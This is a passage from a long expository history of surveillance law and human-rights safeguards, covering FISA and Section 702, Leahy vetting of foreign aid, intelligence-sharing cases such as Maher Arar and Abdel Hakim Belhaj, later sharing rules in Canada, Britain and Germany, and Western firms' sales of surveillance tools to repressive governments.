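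These reforms gave almost no protection to a Uruguayan trade unionist in Buenos Aires. The NSA could read his messages without a court order, and neither FISA nor the executive order stopped an American service from giving his name to the Argentine police.

Two later measures narrowed the difference. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence required agencies to warn any person, foreigner or not, if they learned of a plan to kill or kidnap that person. The rule had exceptions, such as when a warning would endanger a source. It would have applied to the exiles whom Condor hunted. In 2022 President Joe Biden ordered that signals intelligence be necessary and proportionate whatever the target's nationality. His order also required officials to consider possible harm to a person before giving a foreign government intercepted information about them. But the agencies largely apply these rules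 to themselves, and a later administration can withdraw them.

FISA itself has proved easier to evade in a crisis. After September 2001, the Bush administration had the NSA collect messages in the United States without court orders. Large telephone companies cooperated after receiving written assurances that the President had authorised the program. Qwest, a smaller company, refused a request for customers' call records because the government offered no legal order, according to its former chief executive's lawyer. When the program became public, the companies that had cooperated were sued, and in 2008 Congress granted them immunity.

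The same law created Section 702. Agencies use it to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*), along with messages from Americans who write to them. The section expired in June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). It expired after a dispute over requiring a warrant, which worsened when President Trump chose a loyalist to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reform. The warrant they want would protect Americans, but the foreigners the program targets hardly feature in the debate.

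### Aid to foreign police and armies

Section 660 of the Foreign Assistance Act, which Congress passed in December 1974, ended the program that had advised Guatemala's police. Few American laws have come closer to banning the supply of surveillance. Section 660 barred the use of foreign aid money to fund, train or advise foreign police and prisons, or "any program of internal intelligence or surveillance" on behalf of a foreign government.

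Section 660 closed the old police aid office and its academy in Washington, but American aid to foreign police continued. Drug enforcement was exempt from the beginning, and the ban never applied to money from outside the foreign aid budget. Congress also added exceptions. In 1983 it set up a program of antiterrorism training and equipment for friendly countries, and the U.S. Code lists respect for human rights among the program's purposes. Further exceptions followed for El Salvador and Honduras in 1985, and for rebuilding police forces after a conflict in 1996. Congress's auditors counted 125 countries whose police received American training or assistance in fiscal 1990.

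Section 502B of the same act, also from 1974, went further on paper. Its later, binding version forbids security assistance to any government that engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations, except in extraordinary circumstances. The official who took over human rights vetting at the State Department in 2013 wrote in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, that the executive branch "has never once complied with this provision". Successive administrations considered it too vague and too broad. Yet *The Leahy Law* (Royar, 2014), which explained American human rights rules to military attachés on behalf of the Pentagon, quoted Section 502B as the purpose behind them.

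Congress had more success when it named a country, as in its 1976 bans on military aid to Uruguay and Chile, because those bans did not depend on officials agreeing that a pattern of abuse existed. Section 502B also helped to establish the State Department's annual human rights reports, which make it harder for companies and others that supply a foreign security service to claim ignorance of its methods.

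### How Leahy vetting works

The Leahy laws, named after Senator Patrick Leahy, date from the late 1990s. They bar aid to a foreign military or police unit when credible information links it to a gross violation of human rights. They apply to individual units rather than whole governments. One law covers State Department aid and the other covers the Pentagon's. Officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority.

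Vetting starts at the American embassy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025). Staff there check the records of the proposed recipient and his unit, and assess how credible any damaging information is. In most cases officials in Washington then check again. A unit that fails can receive aid only if its government is taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The law covering Pentagon aid also has exceptions for emergencies and a waiver for extraordinary circumstances.

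This procedure depends on knowing which unit will get the aid, but often nobody knows, because the United States supplies an army and the army distributes the equipment. The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Closing a Leahy Law Loophole* (2023) describes an amendment, in full effect since the end of 2022, that covers such cases. As a legal condition of the aid, the recipient government must agree not to pass it to any unit that the United States has identified as an abuser. The value of this assurance still depends on the government that gives it.

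Officials reviewed more than 227,000 cases in fiscal 2024 and rejected 96, about one in 2,400, for gross violations, according to Nepyork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*. The low rate could mean that embassies no longer propose units they expect to fail, which would be a success, but the former vetting official's account also suggests less favorable explanations. Some embassies listed a candidate's unit as "Training Center" to hide where he really served. When officials wanted to train somebody, they could usually find a fault in the evidence against him. American staff also left facts out of their own reports to keep a partner eligible, so the law sometimes made the government less informed about abuse.

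The laws were also supposed to reward governments that punished abusers, but before 2014 neither department had ever told Congress that a country had done enough to regain its aid. The treatment of close allies raises further doubts. According to Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, the State Department examined five Israeli units in 2024 and eventually found all of them eligible. Former officials have said that Israel's cases follow a different process from other countries' cases.

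The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has repeatedly found weaknesses in the human rights vetting of foreign forces. GAO's *Southeast Asia* (2005) called for better human rights reviews of aid to forces in the Philippines, Thailand and Indonesia. A 2013 GAO audit found gaps in the guidance and training for vetting officials. These audits tested whether officials followed the procedure. Finding out whether the procedure prevented any abuse is much harder, and vetting cannot catch a unit that commits its first crime after the training.

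### What the Leahy laws leave out

The former vetting official explains that the departments don't apply either law to intelligence sharing, joint exercises, or training that a partner buys for itself, though they apply both to most kinds of training. Arms sales are also exempt, because the executive branch interprets "assistance" as help paid for with American public money. The State Department vets soldiers and police officers but not civilian security officials.

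The Leahy law also does not cover aid funded by neither the Pentagon nor the two main foreign assistance laws, which seems to leave out the CIA's support for foreign services. Section 127e allows the Pentagon to support foreign forces that work with it on counterterrorism. An article from the Irregular Warfare Initiative criticises Congress for not requiring human rights vetting of those forces. Since 2021, Congress has imposed some human rights requirements on this support without making it subject to the Leahy law.

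Under these rules, the radios for Suharto's headquarters in Indonesia might have required vetting, depending on whose budget paid for them. Robert Martens could still have handed over his lists of names, because the departments do not treat such lists as assistance. Guatemala's police trainers would have found it harder to continue after the murders of 1966 if the State Department had accepted the CIA's report of them as credible.

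### Whether the restrictions cost intelligence or influence

Many officials at the State Department and the Pentagon privately resent the Leahy law, and some consider it a danger to national security. Defenders of surveillance powers make similar complaints about FISA, and in one case they have strong evidence. By the 1990s the Justice Department had built procedures around FISA, known as "the wall", to stop prosecutors from using intelligence surveillance to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants. In August 2001 FBI staff kept a criminal investigator out of the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the September hijackers, because they thought the wall required it. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules, but rules that trained staff misread under pressure can still do harm.

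Other predictions of damage were also wrong. Tordella feared that naming the telegraph companies would discourage others from helping for years, and Levi made much the same argument to the committee on President Ford's behalf. Snider had also wanted to keep the names secret. The committee published them, and the companies faced a hostile hearing and lawsuits. Snider, who stayed in government and later became the CIA's inspector general, found that cooperation with private companies survived. Lawyers became more involved, and responsible officials signed written agreements. He also thought the NSA had become especially scrupulous with Americans' messages, but he was an insider writing before the Bush administration's program.

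The broadest domestic programs had produced little of value, so little was lost when they ended. Of 17,528 FBI domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974, only 1.3% led to a conviction, and about 2% gave advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal. The NSA said it closed SHAMROCK partly because the program was no longer a valuable source. Informers inside violent groups had prevented serious attacks, but Levi's guidelines still allowed the FBI to use them. Section 702 is clearly more productive, since the government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on it. But that figure is weak evidence of how much a warrant requirement for Americans' messages would hurt intelligence work, because the collection on foreigners would continue.

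Leahy vetting led to 96 refusals in a year, so it is unlikely to have lost the United States many partners, although a single refusal may matter if the unit is the only one able to pursue a terrorist group. A more serious objection is that withholding aid reduces American influence. In 1977 Guatemala rejected American military aid after Washington criticised its human rights record, and Israel became one of its main suppliers. The army's worst massacres came a few years later. Ending aid to a regime therefore does not necessarily protect its people, but two decades of close American involvement had not protected Guatemalans either. Supporters of continued engagement often argue that American training teaches foreign forces restraint. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to evaluate such programs, but GAO later found, according to HSToday, that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department had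 assessed whether its human rights training worked.

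## Intelligence sharing after September 2001

The human rights vetting that Congress created for military aid has never covered intelligence sharing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Western services shared far more intelligence with one another and with some governments they had recently treated as enemies. The people named in that intelligence had little protection beyond caveats on its use and assurances from the governments that received it. Public inquiries, leaks and captured files have since revealed how these safeguards worked in practice.

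### Maher Arar

The events that led to Maher Arar's imprisonment in Syria began on 12 October 2001, when he met Abdullah Almalki at an Ottawa café. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) suspected Almalki of links to al-Qaeda, and its officers watched the two men walk in the rain and talk for 20 minutes. They then learned that Arar had named Almalki as his emergency contact on a rental application. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought this justified looking into Arar. But he also found, in the Arar Commission's *Report of the Events Relating to Maher Arar* (2006), that the police never considered Arar a suspect and wanted to interview him as a witness.

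The unit on the case, Project A-O Canada, had skilled investigators, many of them experts in financial crime, but few had any national security training. Late that October the unit asked US Customs to watch for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, describing them as "Islamic Extremist individuals suspected of being linked to the Al Qaeda terrorist movement". O'Connor found no basis for this description. The police had no evidence connecting Mazigh even to Almalki.

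RCMP policy required officers to check information for relevance and reliability before sending it abroad, and to attach a caveat. The unit's managers believed that "caveats were down" after the attacks. They got this impression from instructions passed down orally, but their superiors had not meant that. In April 2002 the unit gave American agencies its entire database on three compact discs, unchecked and without caveats. It also supplied a diagram titled "Bin Laden's Associates: Al Qaeda Organization in Ottawa", which included Arar.

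On 26 September 2002 Arar landed in New York on his way home from Tunisia. The FBI had told the Canadians he was coming and invited them to send questions. The Canadians sent a list and falsely told the FBI that he had been near Washington on the day of the attacks. They also said he had refused an interview and then suddenly left Canada. In fact he had agreed to an interview on certain conditions, and had left five months later.

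The RCMP sent a much better answer on 4 October. It was accurate and carried a caveat, and the RCMP said in it that they could not link Arar to al-Qaeda. But they did not withdraw what they had sent before. They also included material from Canada's security intelligence service without its consent, which broke that service's caveat. Three days later an American immigration official ordered Arar's removal as a member of al-Qaeda, and on 8 October the Americans flew him to Jordan. He was then driven to Syria. He had asked to go to Canada. Fox News' *U.S. Sent Canadian to Syrian Prison on Inaccurate Information* quotes a passage in which O'Connor stressed that Arar had also said Syria would torture him.

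Canadian consular staff had heard from Arar and his brother that the Americans were threatening to send him to Syria, but they did not think it would happen soon. The consular staff and the RCMP, which knew what the Americans had been reading about him, did not share their information with each other.

For almost two weeks, Syrian military intelligence denied holding Arar while it interrogated and tortured him. He stayed in prison for nearly a year. Canada's foreign ministry gave the RCMP and the security service a statement he had made there, without warning them that it was probably a product of torture. The statement made some officials more suspicious of him. In January 2003 the RCMP sent the Syrians questions for Almalki, whom they also held. O'Connor thought this very likely signalled that the RCMP approved of Almalki's detention.

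O'Connor concluded that the Americans had "very likely" relied on Canadian information when they detained and removed Arar, but that no Canadian official had taken part in the decision. He could not be certain, because the United States, Jordan and Syria refused to give evidence. But the Americans had never offered any information of their own to support the removal, and it is hard to see why they would have withheld any they had. Canada apologised to Arar in 2007 and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars. The United States kept him on its watch list despite repeated Canadian requests to take him off it, according to *Arar*, a study by the Canadian research institute IRPP.

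O'Connor believed that caveats would have significantly reduced the risk to Arar. He may have been right, but the fax of 4 October had a caveat and the United States still removed him. The false label probably did more damage than the missing caveats, because a caveat can restrain a partner who means to respect it but doesn't correct false information in the file. O'Connor called sharing with the United States essential and wanted officers to follow the existing checks, not to share less.

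### Abdel Hakim Belhaj and Sami al-Saadi

The Canadian police did not know that Arar would end up in Syria. In two cases from 2004, however, British and American officers knew the prisoners were going to Libya because they were helping to send them there.

Abdel Hakim Belhaj led the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group, which wanted to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi by force, and Sami al-Saadi was its authority on religious law. Both had spent years in Afghanistan. Al-Saadi had met Osama bin Laden twice and says he argued against attacking the United States. In December 2003, after talks with the CIA and MI6, Gaddafi agreed to give up his programmes for weapons of mass destruction. The BBC's *Torture claims raise questions over Libya-Britain ties* describes an extensive exchange of information around that time, based on a shared view that the group was dangerous.

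The details come mainly from files found in Tripoli when Gaddafi's government fell in 2011, many of them in the office of his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. Human Rights Watch's *Delivered Into Enemy Hands* (2012) compares the files with flight records and interviews with 14 former prisoners.

Early in 2004 Belhaj and his pregnant wife, Fatima Boudchar, tried to reach London to ask for asylum, but were detained in Malaysia. The British appear to have told Libya where they were. On 4 March the CIA wrote to the Libyans that it was "committed to rendering" Belhaj to them, and two days later it sent the flight schedule. The couple boarded a commercial flight to London via Bangkok, where the CIA took custody of them. Boudchar says her captors chained her to a wall and gave her no food for five days, then taped her to a stretcher for the flight. The Libyans held her for about four months and Belhaj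 for six years, five of them in solitary confinement.

On 18 March Mark Allen, then head of counterterrorism at MI6, wrote to Kusa to congratulate him on Belhaj's "safe arrival". He said the intelligence had been British, although "I know I did not pay for the air cargo." In the same letter he discussed arrangements for Tony Blair's visit to Gaddafi the following week.

Al-Saadi, his wife and their four children followed at the end of March. MI6 seems to have begun this operation with the Libyans. When the CIA heard that Hong Kong would not let a Libyan aircraft land, it offered to help pay for a foreign one and asked for an assurance that Libya would treat the family humanely. Hong Kong wanted a promise that al-Saadi would not face the death penalty, and Libya replied that the maximum sentence was life imprisonment. Libyan interrogators then beat and whipped him and gave him electric shocks,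 and a court sentenced him to death. He was freed in 2010 after renouncing violence.

Assurances may have done some good in other cases. Several of the returned men told Human Rights Watch that the Libyans had not physically abused them. Some guessed that an agreement with Washington had protected them, while others credited prison reforms by one of Gaddafi's sons. But the State Department's annual reports described torture in Libyan prisons, so the CIA knew the promise came from a government with a record of torture. British and American officers questioned both men in prison, so they had a chance to check whether Libya was keeping its promise.

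Al-Saadi accepted £2.2 million from the British government, according to Middle East Eye's *MI6 chief met Gaddafi shortly before abductions, court papers show*. Belhaj offered in 2013 to settle for £3 and an apology, but the government refused. Ministers argued that English courts could not judge acts in which foreign states had taken part, but the UK Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Belhaj and another (Respondents) v Straw and others (Appellants)* (2017). Prosecutors had decided in 2016 not to charge anyone, according to the civil liberties group Statewatch (2016).

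The Attorney General read the Prime Minister's letter of apology to the House of Commons on 10 May 2018. Hansard's *Thursday 10th May 2018* (2018) gives the full text. Theresa May accepted that "the UK Government's actions contributed to your detention, rendition and suffering", that Britain had shared information about the couple, and that it should have done more to reduce the risk. The government paid Boudchar £500,000, while Belhaj had asked for no money. No defendant admitted legal liability, and the couple withdrew their claims against Allen and against Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary in 2004.

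Few other cases in this history have such strong evidence of what a supplier contributed. The Tripoli papers connect British intelligence to two named prisoners, and the British government has accepted the connection in Belhaj's case. Nobody has established publicly who authorised the help. The BBC reported in *UK government 'approved Abdel Hakim Belhaj's rendition'* that ministers had approved it, but could not determine at what level.

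The operation may also have failed to achieve its own aims. According to Birrell's *MI6 role in Libyan rebels’ rendition ‘helped to strengthen al-Qaida’*, secret papers from the British ambassador's abandoned residence in Tripoli show that British intelligence believed the loss of the two leaders had strengthened al-Qaeda and helped groups that were attacking British troops in Iraq.

Seven weeks after the apology, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported on British conduct between 2001 and 2010. It found 232 cases in which British personnel continued to supply questions or intelligence to partners after they knew or suspected that the partners were mistreating a detainee.

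### Raw intercepts for Israel

In 2009 the NSA agreed terms for giving Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, raw intercepts, meaning that no analyst had yet reviewed them or removed Americans' details. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agreement, the NSA's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2013), four years later. The NSA sent the intercepts "routinely", according to Common Dreams' *NSA Memo Shows US Gives Israel Access to 'Raw' Spy Data* (2013).

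The written limits protected Americans. Unit 8200 agreed not to target them deliberately and to destroy any message to or from an American official as soon as it recognised one. It could keep files identifying other Americans for up to a year. Citizens of the other Five Eyes countries received similar protection. The NSA would train Israeli staff and review samples of the files, but otherwise it relied on the unit to report its own mistakes. Both sides agreed that the memorandum created no legally enforceable rights.

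The intelligence-sharing agreement gave no protection to Palestinians, the people most likely to suffer from misuse. The possible forms of misuse became clearer on 12 September 2014, when 43 reservists and former members of Israel's Unit 8200 publicly refused to take part in further work against Palestinians. In their letter, reported in DW's *Israeli elite unit soldiers condemn army abuses* (2014), they alleged that the unit's intelligence harmed innocent people, served "political persecution" and helped to recruit collaborators. Some told journalists that the unit collected details of people's sexuality, illnesses and debts, which could be used for blackmail.

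Snowden told the journalist James Bamford that the American material included messages from Palestinian Americans, whose relatives in the occupied territories could become targets because of those messages. This is plausible, since the memorandum allowed for such messages in the data. But the reservists' letter did not discuss American intercepts, and no public document links one to the arrest or blackmail of a particular Palestinian.

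The army's spokesman accused the signatories of using their military service to make a political point, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF, fellow reservists condemn refusal letter* (2014). Other reservists from the unit also condemned the letter. In January 2015 the army released all 43 signatories from further service, according to St. Louis Jewish Light's *IDF dismisses reservist signers of refusal letter* (2015). A commentator in Brookings' *Israeli Intelligence Veterans Refusal Letter* thought the protest mattered less to Israeli society than earlier refusals by pilots and ground troops. Outsiders learned a good deal about the unit from the protest, but the collection continued, and the unit later stored Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud.

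### The Saudi interior ministry

In July 2014, The Intercept, an American news site, published another of Snowden's documents, an April 2013 NSA paper about cooperation with Saudi Arabia's interior ministry. The Director of National Intelligence had allowed the agency to expand this cooperation a few months before the paper was written. The NSA planned to help one of the ministry's technical departments directly with analysis, so that the Saudis could use intercepts to find and follow people inside the kingdom who interested both governments.

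Washington had good reason to value this partner, since a Saudi tip in October 2010 led investigators to two bombs hidden in printer cartridges on cargo planes bound for the United States. But the State Department's human rights reports recorded allegations that interior ministry officials tortured prisoners, and in March 2014 the ministry issued regulations that counted promoting atheism as terrorism. If one partner defines terrorism so broadly, limiting the help to people of "mutual" interest is a weak safeguard unless the other partner checks each name.

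American officials therefore knew about the ministry's methods when they offered it more help. The published paper does not identify anyone the Saudis found with that help, so the harm remains unproven.

### Afghanistan's biometric records

A partner government can also fall and leave its records to its enemies, much as the Dutch register passed to the Germans. For nearly two decades, the United States and its allies recorded the fingerprints, irises and faces of millions of Afghans. They wanted to identify bomb-makers from prints on explosives and to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. When the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, they gained access to several systems:

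- American handheld scanners, some of which the Taliban had seized, according to military sources who spoke to The Intercept.
- The Afghan army and police payroll, which held about half a million records. MIT Technology Review found that each had at least 40 pieces of information, including the names of elders who had vouched for a recruit. It had no plan for deleting the data if the Taliban won.
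- The national register of electronic identity cards.

The best evidence of actual use concerns ordinary employment records. Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that the Taliban had searched employment files left by the former government to identify people for arrest and execution. It documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces.

There is less evidence that the Taliban used biometric databases. In March 2022 Human Rights Watch concluded that they may have done so in some cases. Afghans described Taliban officials taking fingerprints and iris scans from detainees. These accounts show that the Taliban had working scanners, but not that they checked the scans against the old government's data. In 2016, bus passengers near Kunduz described gunmen using a fingerprint reader to search for members of the security forces. The gunmen killed several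 people.

No public evidence shows that the captured scanners opened the main American database, as many people feared they would, and the Pentagon kept that database in the United States. But the scanners themselves could store many people's records. In 2022 German researchers bought an old American scanner on eBay for $68 and found on it the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, mostly from Afghanistan and Iraq.

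By mid-2023 the United Nations mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and soldiers. Informers and neighbours could have led the Taliban to many of the victims, and nobody has established how many were found through records of any kind. Biometric records endanger survivors for longer than paper files do, because people can change their names and identity cards but not their fingerprints.

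### What the newer rules require

Four sets of rules on intelligence sharing now go well beyond those that applied in 2002. They differ most in how much risk they accept and who checks the sharing.

| Rule | What it requires before sharing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's Avoiding Complicity Act and directions, 2019 | Officials must not share if this would create a substantial risk of mistreatment that they cannot reduce | An independent review agency, every year |
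| UK Principles, 2019 | Officials must not proceed if they know or believe that torture will follow, and must consult ministers if a real risk remains | The Investigatory Powers Commissioner |
| German Constitutional Court ruling, 2020 | The service needs a specific legal ground and must satisfy itself that the recipient will respect human rights and protect the data | An independent control council |
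| European Court of Human Rights, *Big Brother Watch*, 2021 | National law must say when a service may transfer bulk intercepts, and the recipient must be able to store them safely and limit onward transfer | An independent national body, and the Court itself if someone complains |

Canada has the strictest rule on torture. Under the *Avoiding Complicity in Mistreatment by Foreign Entities Act* (2019), the cabinet issues binding directions to the heads of departments and agencies. Officials may not share information with a partner, however useful that partner is, if a substantial risk of mistreatment remains despite any caveats or assurances. A risk is substantial if it is personal, present and foreseeable, and rests on more than speculation. The directions are a little looser about incoming information, letting an agency act on material that a partner probably obtained through mistreatment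 if this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury.

The British Principles leave more to ministers. They cover torture, unlawful killing and extraordinary rendition, so officers planning another rendition like Belhaj's would have to stop. If there is a real risk of such abuse but no certainty, the presumption is against going ahead. Human rights groups object that a minister can still approve the operation. In 2018 an MP asked the Attorney General to promise that Britain would not share information with partners who flout international law. According to Hansard, he replied that such absolute assurances were difficult to give because the agencies need intelligence to keep people safe. His answer describes the dilemma fairly, but it also means that the safeguard depends on the minister's judgment.

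The German ruling has the widest reach. Foreign journalists had challenged the law under which Germany's BND monitored people abroad. The court rejected the government's argument that the constitution's basic rights did not protect foreigners outside Germany, and so gave them a protection that American law mostly reserves for US persons. It held that the BND must assess the risk to a person before sharing their data, particularly if the recipient might use the data for political persecution. The BND cannot rely on a partner's general promise if there is reason to doubt it. When it searches its intercepts using search terms from a partner, as it did for the NSA at Bad Aibling, it must check those terms and filter the results to protect people such as journalists and lawyers. The court also ruled that the third-party rule must not keep the service's overseers from seeing the files. A new control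 council, with senior judges among its members, began work in January 2022.

In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted bulk interception in principle but found that Britain's former system lacked independent authorisation. It also set a modest standard for sharing intelligence with other states. The sending state must make sure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse, but these need not match its own, and the sender does not have to obtain an assurance before every transfer. The Court applied this standard the same day when it ruled against Sweden, partly because Swedish law did not require officials to consider a person's privacy before sending intelligence abroad.

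These rules might not have saved Arar. Canada's would have made it much harder to send Syria questions to put to Almalki. But in Arar's case, the RCMP sent its files to the United States in 2002, and its officers did not imagine that an ally would deport a Canadian to Damascus. A risk assessment would have helped only if they had considered what the United States might do with the files. O'Connor's demand that police check whether a label is true would probably have helped more.

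### What reviewers have found

Canada has published the most about how its rules work. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews their implementation every year. Its *Review of Departmental Implementation* for 2023 examined sharing in difficult settings, including armed conflicts, and raised concerns about how four bodies assessed risks and documented their decisions. Two of the four were the RCMP and the security intelligence service, the agencies at the centre of the Arar inquiry. NSIRA also reminded departments that an operational need or a valued relationship does not replace the duty to deal with the risk.

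The review also describes a case in which the Act worked as intended. The defence department and the armed forces decided not to share information because they could not reduce the risk. The public summary omits the partner's identity and what was lost by refusing. NSIRA ordered five bodies to study sharing with countries at war, and they delivered the results in 2026.

Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, was among the four bodies with weaknesses. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) describes continued efforts to apply the Act better across the department, but this is the department's own account. Outside reviews reach the public slowly. In March 2026, NSIRA still listed its review of sharing in 2024 as "submitted".

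In Britain the Commissioner inspects a sample of cases and publishes a short account each year, usually without naming the partner. His report for 2018 describes a case from before the new Principles, in which a foreign service arrested someone after MI5 had passed on intelligence. The detainee then told a British consular official of torture. The campaign group Reprieve matched the details to Jagtar Singh Johal, a Scottish Sikh activist whom Indian police arrested in 2017. Johal says the police gave him electric shocks, which India denies. The British government has not confirmed that the case is his. If Reprieve is right, the partner was India, a democracy and an important ally, and officials are least likely to think they need an assurance from a partner of that kind.

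Germany's control council reports mainly to a parliamentary committee that meets in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has stopped a transfer. Campaigners went back to the Constitutional Court in 2023 because they thought the new law still gave the BND too much freedom. The European Court of Human Rights has moved further towards protecting foreigners. In September 2023 it held that people living abroad can complain about British interception of their messages if the interception takes place in Britain, but they still have to suspect that someone read the messages or passed them on.

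## Surveillance tools sold by companies, from apartheid South Africa to Pegasus

The rules on intelligence sharing bind governments, but a company that sells surveillance equipment to a foreign police force is limited mainly by its own contract terms, export law and the risk that victims will sue. Companies and governments began testing these limits in the 1970s, over sales to South Africa.

### Polaroid's ban on government sales

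Under apartheid, Black South Africans over 16 had to carry a reference book, or pass, and show it to any policeman who asked. It contained their photograph and recorded where they worked and whether they could be in a "white" area. A central bureau in Pretoria kept the matching files. Police arrested hundreds of thousands of people a year under the pass laws. Polaroid's instant film suited this system because a clerk could produce a photograph in about a minute.

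In October 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid's headquarters in Massachusetts, and her colleague Ken Williams came across a sample identity card for South Africa's mines department. They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and put up leaflets headed "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds". They wanted the company to leave South Africa, condemn apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements.

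Polaroid stopped direct sales to the South African government and sent employees to look at conditions there. In January 1971 it announced what it called an experiment. It would stay in the country, but its distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would sell nothing to the government and would pay Black staff better, and Polaroid would fund Black education. In February it fired Hunter, who was campaigning for a boycott.

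The pay rises and grants did happen, but the sales ban depended on Frank & Hirsch, the local distributor, which could make money by breaking it. Indrus Naidoo, a former political prisoner who had worked for the firm, obtained copies of its paperwork. Drawing on these, the *Boston Globe* reported in November 1977 that Frank & Hirsch had kept supplying film to government departments, including the bureau that issued the passes. It had delivered film in unmarked boxes and billed some of it through a Johannesburg pharmacy. Polaroid confirmed the sales and ended the distributorship, which ended its business in South Africa.

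There is no sign that the ban left the government short of film. Even a ban that was obeyed might not have done so, since by Polaroid's account its products made only a minority of the pass photographs. Still, a campaign by a few employees got a large American company to publicly name a customer it would refuse, which was unusual. But Polaroid could check end use only by asking the distributor, and the sales came to light only through a leak from inside the firm.

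### IBM and the 1978 export ban

IBM's contribution is harder to assess. It bid in the 1960s to supply the computers for Black South Africans' pass records, but lost to ICL, a British company. IBM did supply machines for the register of everyone else, which recorded each person's official race. Race determined where people could live and whom they could marry, so this register also served apartheid, although it left out most of the people who suffered under it. In the late 1970s IBM's chairman, Frank Cary, said the company had investigated every report of repressive use and found no such use. That is true only if a racial register counts as ordinary administration, as Dehomag's 1933 census had.

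In November 1977 the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa. The US Commerce Department went further in February 1978 and banned the export of any American goods or technical data, including film, computers and spare parts, to the South African army and police. But civilian departments ran the pass system and the race register. President Reagan did not bar computer exports to the pass authorities by name until September 1985, and South Africa repealed the pass laws the next year.

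Companies in other countries could also sell what American ones could not. IBM sold its South African subsidiary in 1987, and the new local owners kept distributing IBM machines. The bans probably made computers more expensive and harder to maintain for the police. Nobody has shown that the bans prevented arrests under the pass laws, perhaps because, as IBM's lost bid suggests, another supplier was ready to take the contract when one dropped out.

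### Monitoring centres from Europe

European telephone companies have to give the police a way to tap calls under a warrant. Manufacturers that built the equipment for this also sold it to governments whose police needed no meaningful warrant. Three cases became public between 2009 and 2011:

- Iran: Nokia Siemens Networks, a Finnish-German company, had supplied a monitoring centre for mobile calls in 2008. Isa Saharkhiz, a journalist arrested after the disputed election of June 2009, said agents had traced him through his phone. He sued the company in the United States and later dropped the case.
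- Bahrain: interrogators showed the activist Abdul Ghani al-Khanjar transcripts of his text messages in 2010. The monitoring system came from Siemens, and its successor companies maintained it.
- Syria: the Italian company Area was installing a system to monitor the country's internet in 2011, while the army was shooting protesters. It stopped after journalists reported the project.

The Syrian system was to include components from Qosmos, a French firm. Qosmos later sued the broadcaster France 24 and a former employee over a report about its alleged complicity in torture but lost, according to TRENDS MENA. Press coverage worked in Syria because the engineers had not finished the system, whereas in Iran and Bahrain the equipment was already running when the public heard of it.

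### Amesys in Libya

The best-documented sale was to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, at a time when the CIA and MI6 were also working with his intelligence services. The French company i2e, later called Amesys, sold him an internet surveillance system named Eagle in December 2006, according to a Mediapart investigation republished in Afriques en Lutte's *Libye -Affaire Amesys*. The company's main contact was Gaddafi's intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi. A French court had convicted Senussi in 1999 of organising the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people, so Amesys almost certainly knew whom it was dealing with.

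A retired French soldier who helped train the Libyans explained how Eagle worked in a *Le Figaro* interview, reprinted in the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) dossier *L'affaire Amesys* (2014). Libyans mostly used foreign websites, so engineers could capture 98% of the country's traffic by tapping its international internet connection. Eagle copied emails, chats, browsing and internet calls to a server. Junior operators read the traffic of known suspects and wrote reports. About twenty officers at three sites in Tripoli chose keywords to find new suspects and passed the results to the high command.

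In training exercises, the French instructors taught the Libyans to put a whole university under surveillance and pick out suspicious people by keyword. They also demonstrated how to find every Libyan who read *Le Figaro* or *Le Monde* online. Neither exercise seems aimed at catching terrorists or distributors of child pornography, which Amesys has said was Eagle's purpose.

The company's other arguments are stronger. According to Silicon UK, it pointed out that Western governments were then courting Gaddafi as an ally against al-Qaeda. It also maintained that the system could monitor only a few thousand internet links. A sales brochure described a much more powerful version of Eagle, but Silicon UK observed that this was not the version first supplied to Libya. The trainer's account is better evidence of what the Libyans had, and it contradicts the company's claim about the system's scale.

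### Who was identified through Eagle

In August 2011, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter found Amesys manuals, posters and surveillance files in an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli. The reporter's article is available as CorpWatch's *LIBYA*. One of the files was on Khaled Mehiri, a Libyan journalist. *Life Under the Gaze of Gadhafi's Spies* (2011) describes how agents using the Amesys system intercepted an email in which he proposed a story to al-Jazeera about the regime's hollow anti-corruption campaign. They then read his emails and Facebook messages for months and filed the printouts.

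By the autumn of 2011 human rights groups were accusing Amesys of complicity in torture, but no victims had yet joined their case. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Was Gaddafi ‘cyber spying’ on opponents in the UK?* (2011) found opponents' details in a draft of the system's manual, but no evidence that anyone had suffered because of it. Then, in the summer of 2013, five Libyans testified before judges in Paris. All five had been arrested and tortured in early 2011, and their interrogators had confronted them with their own electronic messages.

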